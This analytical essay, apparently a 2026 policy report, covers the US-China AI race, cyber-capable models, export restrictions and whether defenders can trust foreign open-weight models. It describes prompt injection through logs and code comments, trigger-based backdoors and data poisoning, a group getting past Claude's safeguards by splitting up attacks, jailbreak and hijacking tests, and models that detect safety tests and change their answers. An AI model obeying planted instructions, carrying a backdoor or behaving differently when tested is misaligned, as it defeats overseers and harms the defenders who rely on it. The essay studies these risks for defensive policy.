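Some researchers study the idea of an AI race separately from an actual race, because the idea can do harm even if nobody is racing yet. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) considers the risks of both, including conflict and less care over safety. A government that hears its rival is racing may start to race, and its rival may then do the same. Rendall and colleagues think China could start racing for this reason, though they say it does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

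Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, later went further. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he argues that the companies racing to AGI are American.

Many of the people who describe AI as a US-China race have something to sell or regulation to avoid. Transformer lists many examples in an article based on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, the head of Scale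 AI, a defence contractor, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

A claim can be true even if the company making it stands to profit. Nvidia profits from selling chips to China, Anthropic profits from weaker Chinese competitors, and at most one of them can be right about chip controls. But the examples show that people can use the race story to support almost any request, which is a reason to check what China's government has said and done.

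### Is China trying to win the same race?

In 2017 China's government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and American officials and defence companies began to worry about losing. However, the plans that followed focus mostly on using AI rather than on reaching superintelligence first. The most comprehensive of them, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry, help the economy and cope with an ageing population, and never mentions AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only to say that China will "explore development paths" towards it.

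China's spending also suggests that it is not racing to build AGI. The usual American method would take an enormous concentration of chips, and Transformer reports no concerted effort by Beijing to pool the country's computing power. Z.ai, whose chief executive has spoken of pursuing AGI, had raised about $2 billion up to and including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that bigger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

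This evidence is limited because a government would not publish a secret programme in a five-year plan, and the low spending could reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of ambition. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, told Axios it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good" (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*). He offered no evidence, but Americans would be foolish to plan as if it were impossible.

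A state can also want the best hacking tools without wanting AGI. China's military could treat AI as an ordinary technology, like electricity, and still use each new model for espionage. At least some Chinese specialists see cyber security as a contest they are losing. Anthropic quotes one who compared Mythos Preview to "a fully automatic Gatling gun" facing people who were still sharpening their swords. So although the evidence against a Chinese race to superintelligence is fairly good, it does little to address the fear behind the June export control, which concerned military intelligence.

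### How Chinese speakers describe AI

China's main economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the state newspaper People's Daily. No country won a race for electricity, and countries that adopted it late still benefited, so the comparison makes an AI race seem rather pointless. The comparison also suits the Chinese government, because China is behind in chips but strong in manufacturing, where it can use AI.

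In international debates, China calls AI safety "a global public good" and argues that a few countries should not monopolise decisions about risk, according to the Inquirer opinion column *AI's greatest risk*. If other governments accepted this, China would gain a larger role in writing the rules and a good argument against American export controls. Smaller countries, which now have little say, could gain too.

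Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026 with the message that science should be global. This had obvious appeal to foreigners, who lost access to Fable 5 under an order issued the same month. Z.ai does give its weights away, and Hugging Face benefited from this when it needed a model. But free weights also attract users abroad who might not trust a Chinese company with their data, and they help Z.ai compete with better American models that cost more.

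*How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) uses the Hugging Face case to criticise Washington for portraying Chinese open models as a threat. Wei, a former correspondent for China's state broadcaster, suggests that the greatest challenge may now be who builds the best system for governing AI. This view still treats AI as a contest, but one in which having fewer chips matters less.

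Open Chinese models don't prove that the Chinese government is cooperative. Chinese companies can publish weights for commercial reasons while their government hacks its rivals, just as American companies can sell models abroad while the US government does the same. Anthropic also observed in May that Chinese companies seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves, although Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 as an open model in July is an important exception.

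### Does going fast pay?

Whatever the two countries say, it matters whether either would benefit from racing. A simple game helps show where people disagree. Suppose each country can either go fast or be careful, which means testing models and adding safeguards before release. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for each country, with the American result first. The letter *x* is what a country gets if it goes fast while the other is careful.

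| | China is careful | China goes fast |
|---|---:|---:|
| The US is careful | 3, 3 | 1, *x* |
| The US goes fast | *x*, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose *x* is 4, because a country that goes fast alone gains a large advantage. If China is careful, the United States gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If China goes fast, the United States gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. Going fast is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice. Both therefore go fast and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and many people describe the AI race this way, as in the title of RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

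Now suppose that going fast while the other country is careful can cause an accident that hurts both. A company might rush its testing and lose control of a model that then breaks into systems everywhere. If this risk cuts *x* from 4 to 2, being careful becomes the best reply to a careful rival, since 3 is more than 2. Going fast is still the best reply to a fast rival. The game now has two stable outcomes, one where both countries are careful and one where both go fast, and they could end up in either.

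Each country's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. If the United States thinks China will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, to the United States. When *x* is 2, going fast is worth 2 whatever China does, so being careful is better if *p* is more than one half. For any *x* below 3, being careful is better if *p* is more than 1/(4 − *x*). When *x* is 2.5, for instance, the United States would have to be more than two-thirds sure that China will be careful. When *x* is above 3, going fast is better however much the United States trusts China.

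The disagreement over the race is therefore partly about the value of *x*. If the fast country gets 4 from success and nothing from an accident, *x* falls below 3 once the chance of an accident exceeds one in four. The intrusion at Hugging Face shows that accidents of this general kind can happen, but the damage was limited, and we cannot infer from one case whether the chance of a disaster is one in four or one in four thousand.

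Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, has argued for years that *x* may be low. In Time in 2023, she compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where each person may do best to walk slowly. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she argues that companies are certainly building AI as fast as they can, but that people often confuse this with its being in their interest to do so. She compares them to cities that compete to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether treasure or an enemy is inside. *The Selfish Moratorium* reports a more formal analysis by Roussel and colleagues, who find that under certain conditions a country could support a halt to superintelligence for purely selfish reasons.

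Anthropic's warning about authoritarian power bears on the payoff of 1 that a careful country gets when its rival goes fast. If losing to China would mean worldwide repression, that payoff might be 0 for the United States. With *x* still at 2, the United States would then need to be more than two-thirds sure that China would be careful, rather than more than half sure, for being careful to be the better choice. Cooperation would be harder but could still be rational, and reliable ways of checking on China would be more valuable.

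The game's main weakness is that it treats each country as a single player. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that American companies are mostly racing one another, an agreement with China would not slow them unless the US government also restrained them.

### Would rivals be safer if they knew more about each other?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) found that rivals are often no safer when each knows how strong the other is. In its model, several teams compete to build a very powerful AI first. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

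The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. At 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams when *µ* is 1.5, calculated from the model's formulas.

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 33% |
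| Both teams' capabilities | 52% | 30% |

In both columns, teams are safest when they don't know how strong they or their rivals are, because that knowledge can give them a reason to take risks. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a strong team that knows its rival is close behind takes risks to stay ahead. Compared with teams that know only their own strength, teams that also know their rival's are slightly less safe when enmity is high and slightly safer when it is lower. Reducing enmity improves safety in every row, and by more than any change between the last two rows.

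Ding quotes this model against Anthropic's claim that a close race discourages safety, but the passage he quotes is about the effect of adding more teams when each team knows only its own capability. The model supports Anthropic on the value of a lead. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the safety level is 0.5, and a longer lead alone would raise it. But if the leader took measures that lengthened its lead to 0.45 and also raised enmity to 0.9, the safety level would still be 0.5. Ding's warning about chip controls follows the same logic.

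In the model, the important lead is over the team in second place. For Anthropic, that team is OpenAI or Google, so a two-year American lead over China would leave Anthropic under the same pressure from them. Anthropic could answer that the US government would be more willing to regulate all American companies if China were far behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the government wants to use its lead to improve safety, and that the current one has shown little sign of wanting to.

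The model also concerns knowledge of how close each side is to the next powerful AI, not the exchange of patches or warnings of attacks. A country can report a security flaw in widely used software without revealing how close it is.

### How the race affects decisions about security

On 21 May 2026, Trump called off the signing of his executive order on AI and cyber security about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington, Lawfare reports. The order was expected to direct agencies to use AI models to strengthen federal networks' defences, and to create the voluntary review of new models, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that America was ahead of China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Sacks had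 all spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

Some of Nextgov's sources gave a more ordinary reason for the delay, that several chief executives could not attend. Trump signed a version 12 days later, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear how much had changed. The delay probably did little harm, but Trump's explanation is a problem for Anthropic's theory, because he treated the US lead as a reason to avoid even a voluntary safety process. Anthropic might reply that the lead, which Sacks put at six to nine months in June, was still too short for Trump to feel comfortable.

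Sacks applied similar reasoning to safeguards after the Hugging Face case. Forlini reports that he wrote "We're only making ourselves less competitive" about limits on tasks that Chinese models perform. He has a point about requests that a free model will answer anyway. But if providers always lifted such limits, the least careful developer of a strong model would set the standard for everyone. They would also overlook cases where a safeguard still works, such as when only the American model can do the task or when an attacker lacks the hardware to run a large model privately.

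The idea of a race also encourages governments to treat access to a model as a national advantage. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a government preparing for a war fought with AI has reason to keep its best systems even from third countries, because they might leak chips or secrets to the enemy. A hospital in one of those countries would then have weaker tools against criminals unconnected to the war. American defenders also lost access in June, and Stamos said Chinese military hackers were probably "laughing hilariously" at Americans for cutting each other off.

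Believing in the race can also lead to the opposite policy. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity can be America's secret weapon in the AI race*, David Wade, a former State Department chief of staff, and Courtney Manning, who works on AI competition with China, argue that the country the world trusts will win. They want Washington to help American companies sell AI security tools abroad, and they criticise broad export controls for straining alliances in return for about a year's advantage. Foreign defenders would do much better under this policy than under the June order, though they would still depend on American suppliers. The policy offers nothing to defenders in China, and criminals can use unpatched machines there to attack other countries.

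Cooperation suffers most when people assume that whatever helps one side must hurt the other. After Senator Bernie Sanders discussed international AI regulation with two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill, the head of a lobby group funded by Meta claimed that lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation "set the global standard". At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said the American Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Even so, in the spring of 2026 the two governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

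## How much time does restricting a model buy defenders?

Keeping a model from most of the world helps defenders only while attackers cannot get anything as good elsewhere. During that time, the chosen defenders can fix flaws that attackers have no easy way to find. If an open-weight model then matches the restricted one, attackers have tools as good as the chosen defenders have, while most defenders still don't. A restriction therefore gives defenders at most the time it takes a rival or open-weight model to catch up. In 2026, that gap was roughly four to seven months for cyber skills.

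### How testers measured the gap

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models trail hosted ones by giving both the same tasks, finding a hosted model with similar results to the open-weight one, and counting the time between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a website or working out how a program works without its source code. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier.

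The other kind of test has a model attack a simulated company network. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and a full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall from losing track of a long plan rather than from a lack of hacking skill.

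In AISI's internal tests, the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so open-weight models were catching up. But the July result could not show whether they would keep pace with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April had made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen since it began testing.

Epoch AI combines results from many cyber benchmarks into one score. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best hosted models had reached 171. Some scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points may not mean much.

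Open-weight models seem to lag further in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI put the general gap at four months in May, and Raschka measured 93 days in December, though with a different method and a newer open-weight model.

### The tests of Kimi K3 and its successor

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. CAISI (2026) does not convert the results into months, but they show a clear gap between Kimi K3 and the most capable models. In one test, models had to build exploits in stages for 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The last and most serious stage is running any code the attacker likes on the target. Kimi K3 never managed this, while the most capable models did so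 for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Kimi reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. CAISI calls these results preliminary because the two institutes could run only a few tests.

Moonshot closed much of this gap by the autumn. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new networks with stronger security. Kimi completed the attack on the easiest network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). With so few attempts, that is effectively a tie. Both failed on the hardest network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already broken into.

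Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so that level of skill became available to anyone after about five months. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had used the earlier Mythos Preview since April, which gave them a head start of seven months at most. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects that during 2027 open-weight models will match the hosted models of December 2026.

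### Why real attacks may not follow the gap

The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones. One of them, The Last Ones, has no defenders, was built with a path through it, and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms. A clumsy model can therefore score as well as a stealthy one that would do much better against a real company. If the best hosted models are stealthier, their lead in attacking well-defended networks could be longer than the tests show.

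Other differences favour users of weaker models. Kimi K3 got only about halfway through The Last Ones on average, but it finished the attack in one of its ten attempts. If it had a one-in-ten chance against each of ten similar companies, it would have about a 65% chance of breaking into at least one, and a criminal who wants a ransom may not care which. Attempts are also cheap, since each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost AISI about $42. Repeated attempts help less against a single well-guarded target, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

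Attackers can also let a model use more tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on each attempt. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. GPT-5.3-Codex could complete half of the tasks that take an expert about 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran the tasks it had failed with a limit of 10 million tokens, that figure rose to 10.5 hours. An attacker who lets an older model use more tokens may therefore gain as much as one who waits for a newer model.

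Safeguards reduce the gap further. For the joint test, the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An attacker with an ordinary account cannot do this, and so gets a less useful model than the one tested. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks. For some attackers, the best open-weight model may already be more useful than the best American model they can get.

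The general gap may be longer than it looks. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. The finding concerned general ability rather than hacking, and AISI builds its own networks, so AISI's estimates are probably less affected.

### What attackers use

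Capable groups can get past the safeguards on hosted American models. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group linked to the Chinese state had misused Claude in a large espionage campaign. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* recounts that the group split complex attacks into smaller pieces and automated 80% to 90% of the operations. But Anthropic could see the group's requests, which would have been impossible if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines.

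By June 2026, attackers had a good open-weight alternative. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. A security executive told Axios that the model could help intruders move through a network and combine exploits much as an elite human attacker would. This is evidence of attackers' interest and the model's ability, but it doesn't show how many people were using the model in attacks.

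In their joint warning about frontier models that same month, the Five Eyes agencies wrote of the coming change, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep these capabilities from malicious users, and he agrees because open-weight models are advancing. But the gap AISI measured was also a matter of months, so the warning is consistent with restricting a model to give defenders time to prepare.

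On 3 November, NCSC officials said that software makers were finding far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were using agent frameworks, programs that let a model plan and carry out an attack step by step (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Security professionals had built these frameworks to test their clients' defences. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October.

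The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks to the frameworks together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to hosted models. So attackers used both open and hosted models, and closing off either source would leave them the other.

None of the weaknesses in these attacks was new. The attackers looked for forgotten passwords and keys, badly protected connections and other ordinary mistakes, but did so faster and more thoroughly than people could. The NCSC believes good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it saw. The attackers' reliance on known weaknesses probably explains how AI-assisted attacks could rise without much exploitation of newly found flaws. It also limits what restricting the best model can achieve, because an attacker looking for a forgotten password does not need Mythos. Restricting it matters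 more for software whose flaws only the best models can find.

### An illustration with 10,000 flaws

Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software. If its developer gives it only to selected partners, they fix 1,000 flaws a month, whereas if everyone has it, all defenders together fix 2,500 a month. We can compare the two policies by counting flaw-months, where one flaw-month is one flaw left unfixed for one month while attackers have tools as good as the model.

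With immediate release, attackers get the model on the same day as defenders. The number of flaws falls steadily from 10,000 to zero over four months, averaging 5,000, so the total is 5,000 × 4 = 20,000 flaw-months.

With a six-month restriction, the partners fix 6,000 flaws and leave 4,000. All defenders then get the model and fix the rest in 1.6 months. If attackers get equal tools only when the restriction ends, the total is 2,000 × 1.6 = 3,200 flaw-months. But if attackers have equal tools from the start, the first six months also count. An average of 7,000 flaws are open over those months, which adds 42,000 flaw-months and brings the total to 45,200.

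The last column of the table supposes that each patch takes another two months to reach users' machines.

| Policy | When attackers get equal tools | Flaw-months | With two months to install |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Immediate release | At once | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Six-month restriction | After six months | 3,200 | 13,200 |
| Six-month restriction | At once | 45,200 | 65,200 |

A government that doesn't know what tools attackers have can still use these totals. If attackers either have equal tools from the start or get them after six months, restriction is better as long as the chance that they have them from the start is below 40%. The installation delay raises this threshold to about 52%, because fixes need time to reach users before attackers can find the same flaws.

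The measured gap suggests that attackers would get equal tools before the restriction ends. If they catch up after four months and the restriction lasts six, the total without the installation delay is 13,200 flaw-months, which is still better than immediate release. But if the developer ends the restriction as soon as attackers catch up, the total falls to 7,200, because all defenders start work two months earlier. The restriction stops being worthwhile if attackers catch up in less than about three months. A developer should therefore decide when to end the restriction by watching the best open-weight models, rather than set a fixed date.

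The result also depends on whether wider access speeds up repairs. If overworked maintainers could fix only 1,250 flaws a month even when everyone had the model, immediate release would produce 40,000 flaw-months rather than 20,000. If attackers had equal tools all along, immediate release would still be better than a restriction, but by only 8,400 flaw-months instead of 25,200.

The calculation assumes that all flaws are equally serious, although the selected partners would probably work on the most important software first. It also assumes that programmers add no new flaws, and that attackers with equal tools find every flaw that defenders have not fixed. Most importantly, it ignores the risk to people who haven't installed a patch, since publishing the patch can show attackers where the flaw is.

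### How quickly do defenders fix the flaws that AI finds?

Well-staffed projects can fix flaws very quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them highly serious, and that Mozilla released fixes in Firefox 148. After Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Linux kernel maintainers patched more than 1,000 flaws in one month in the autumn.

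Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the company's speed equally to the model and to better techniques for directing models and filtering out false reports. A project without staff to apply these techniques would gain less from the same access. By late May, other open-source projects had patched only a small share of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, though many of the reports were recent.

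These figures count repairs by software makers and do not show how soon users installed them. Mozilla normally keeps the details of a bug private for several months after releasing the fix, because some users are slow to update. This precaution is becoming less effective. Firefox is open source, and a fix sometimes appears in its public code before the update reaches users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave such fixes to GLM-5.3 in an offline test. Without human help, the model built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker copy files from a user's computer. The researchers who ran the test could not do the same to Chrome.

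Keeping source code secret offers limited protection. Anthropic researchers gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The model used them to build eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

A restriction therefore gives defenders less time than the capability gap suggests. An attacker without Mythos may be unable to find a flaw, but once a Glasswing partner publishes the fix, the attacker may be able to work out the flaw from it using a weaker open-weight model. Users are then safe only if they install the fix first. Giving partners an extra month to find flaws does little to help a hospital that takes three months to install patches.

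### Saxe's case for wide release

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that restriction is a losing strategy and that companies should make the best hosted models widely available and watch closely for abuse. He thinks defenders would benefit most because they greatly outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can examine their own software before they release it. They also have more room to improve. A skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means, so AI adds less to its abilities.

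Saxe also argues that withholding hosted models does little to hinder attackers, because open-weight models are only a few months behind, and attackers can remove those models' safeguards and train them further for hacking. He thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on hosted models because the provider can monitor attackers and cut off their access. If he is right, wide release would give defenders an advantage that attackers mostly could not share.

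He would go further and have American companies release stronger open-weight models too. He admits that attackers would use them, but he worries more about Western countries running their systems on Chinese models.

AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and Anthropic justified Glasswing the same way. This is the main argument for staged release, in which a developer gives a model to important defenders first and to others later. Even Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3, withholding the weights for two weeks while vetted partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

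The two sides disagree mainly about how much attackers would gain from the wider release itself. Saxe thinks they would gain little because they have open-weight models and would avoid the hosted ones. Supporters of staged release think attackers would gain a lot, because the best models can do things open-weight models can't yet do and safeguards sometimes fail.

Suppose, in the illustration, that an open-weight model will catch up in five months, as Kimi did with Mythos 5. If a company releases its hosted model to everyone and monitoring keeps attackers out, defenders fix all 10,000 flaws in four months and there are no flaw-months. If monitoring fails completely, there are 20,000 flaw-months. Restricting the model for five months produces 5,000 whether or not monitoring works. Leaving aside the time to install patches, wide release is better only if the chance that monitoring fails is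 below 25%.

The evidence since Saxe wrote in July is mixed. The Claude campaign and the trade in illegal access show that attackers do use hosted models, so he is too confident that they will avoid them. But the NCSC's account of attacks on familiar weaknesses supports his view that attackers don't need the best models for most of their work. It also supports his advice that defenders should first fix problems such as exposed administrator pages, missing multi-factor authentication and old software with known flaws.

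Saxe also wrote that the crisis predicted by supporters of restriction had not arrived, an argument that was stronger in July than it is now. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", and mentions reports that incident responders were under strain. Lambert also sees signs of defenders rushing to repair the internet, as Saxe had hoped. David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. If he is right, defenders will need time as well as access, and releasing a model to all of them at once will not make them ready to use it.

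## Can a defender trust a model built in a rival country?

The Chinese government employs hackers who break into Western networks, and Chinese companies make the best models that a Western defender can download and keep. A security team might reasonably want such a model and also be suspicious of it. How suspicious the team should be depends on where the model runs and what the team asks it to do.

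### What running a private copy fixes

A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did, does not have to send its intrusion logs to anyone abroad. According to Semafor, Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, thinks safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server rather than on who made the model. She is right about data, but some faults are in the model itself and remain whichever server it runs on.

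The company also keeps its access to the copy, whatever the developer or a government decides. But nobody can patch copies of an open-weight model that are already in use, as the research group FAR.AI points out in *Security Stress Test*.

Running a private copy of a model does not remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date. The backdoor is in the weights, so the company downloads it with the model.

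It also does not remove a weakness that all language models share to some degree. They cannot reliably tell text they should only read from instructions they should follow. An intruder who expects a model to examine the log could leave an instruction in it to ignore a certain file. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) studies the same problem in programming, where an instruction hidden in a code comment can lead a model to write insecure code for a programmer who only asked it to finish the program.

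Both remaining risks, backdoors and planted instructions, are worse in incident response than in most office work, because the model reads text that an attacker wrote. An attacker who knows a backdoor's trigger can include it in the malicious code. But few attackers would know the trigger, whereas anyone can plant an instruction. A hospital dealing with a criminal gang should therefore worry mostly about planted instructions. A defence contractor that suspects Chinese state hackers has more reason to worry about a backdoor in a Chinese model.

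### The US government's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed official test of a Chinese model's security. It is dated 8 July, the day before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. The table shows some of the capability scores it reports, in per cent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
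| Building exploits for flaws in Chrome's V8 software | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing reported software bugs | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

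CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June. It rated the model's overall ability as on a par with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability as on a par with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On three sets of competition mathematics, every model scored at least 95%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 at rewriting programs, in an unpublished CAISI test that developers could not have trained for.

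CAISI also tested for agent hijacking, in which planted instructions take over a model working as an agent. It put each model in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contained an attacker's instructions. For each model and situation, it chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks and tried to get the model to carry out four malicious tasks. These attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2. An automated system then kept generating new attacks tailored to each model, all aimed at a single malicious task. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the American hosted models.

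These results are encouraging for defenders, but the tests used an office inbox rather than intrusion logs, and they relied on public attacks, whereas a capable intruder would write a new one. The comparison with American models is also uneven, because CAISI tested those models with their providers' surrounding safeguards switched on and GLM-5.2 with none, as it would run on a private machine. Those safeguards may explain some of the American models' advantage, and a defender could add its own filter to GLM-5.2.

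CAISI tested jailbreaks on GLM-5.2 using 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. The model refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI notes that anyone running a private copy can remove the refusals, so these tests measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone.

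The assessment does not include a test for backdoors. CAISI ran the weights on its own cloud servers, so the results apply to private copies and may not hold for Z.ai's online service.

CAISI also belongs to one of the rival governments. It is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic and wants American AI to sell abroad. However, CAISI reported that the Chinese model led its class and resisted every public hijacking attack, which an agency trying to discredit the model would be unlikely to report. The two hacking tests are public, so anyone can repeat them, but outsiders have to trust CAISI's hijacking and jailbreak results.

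China also has assessors, including CAICT, a government research institute that rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". But it made most of the results anonymous, and a defender cannot use a rating without knowing which model it belongs to. All 15 models are also older than GLM-5.2.

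A model may detect that it is being tested, whoever runs the test. TNW's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports a measure of how often models detect a test and adjust their answers. GLM 5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, scored 39% and Kimi K2.6 scored 60%. Claude 4.5 Opus, an American model, scored highest at nearly 80%, so there is reason to discount good results from American models as well.

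### How few documents can plant a backdoor

A model can have a backdoor without its developer knowing. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of this text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

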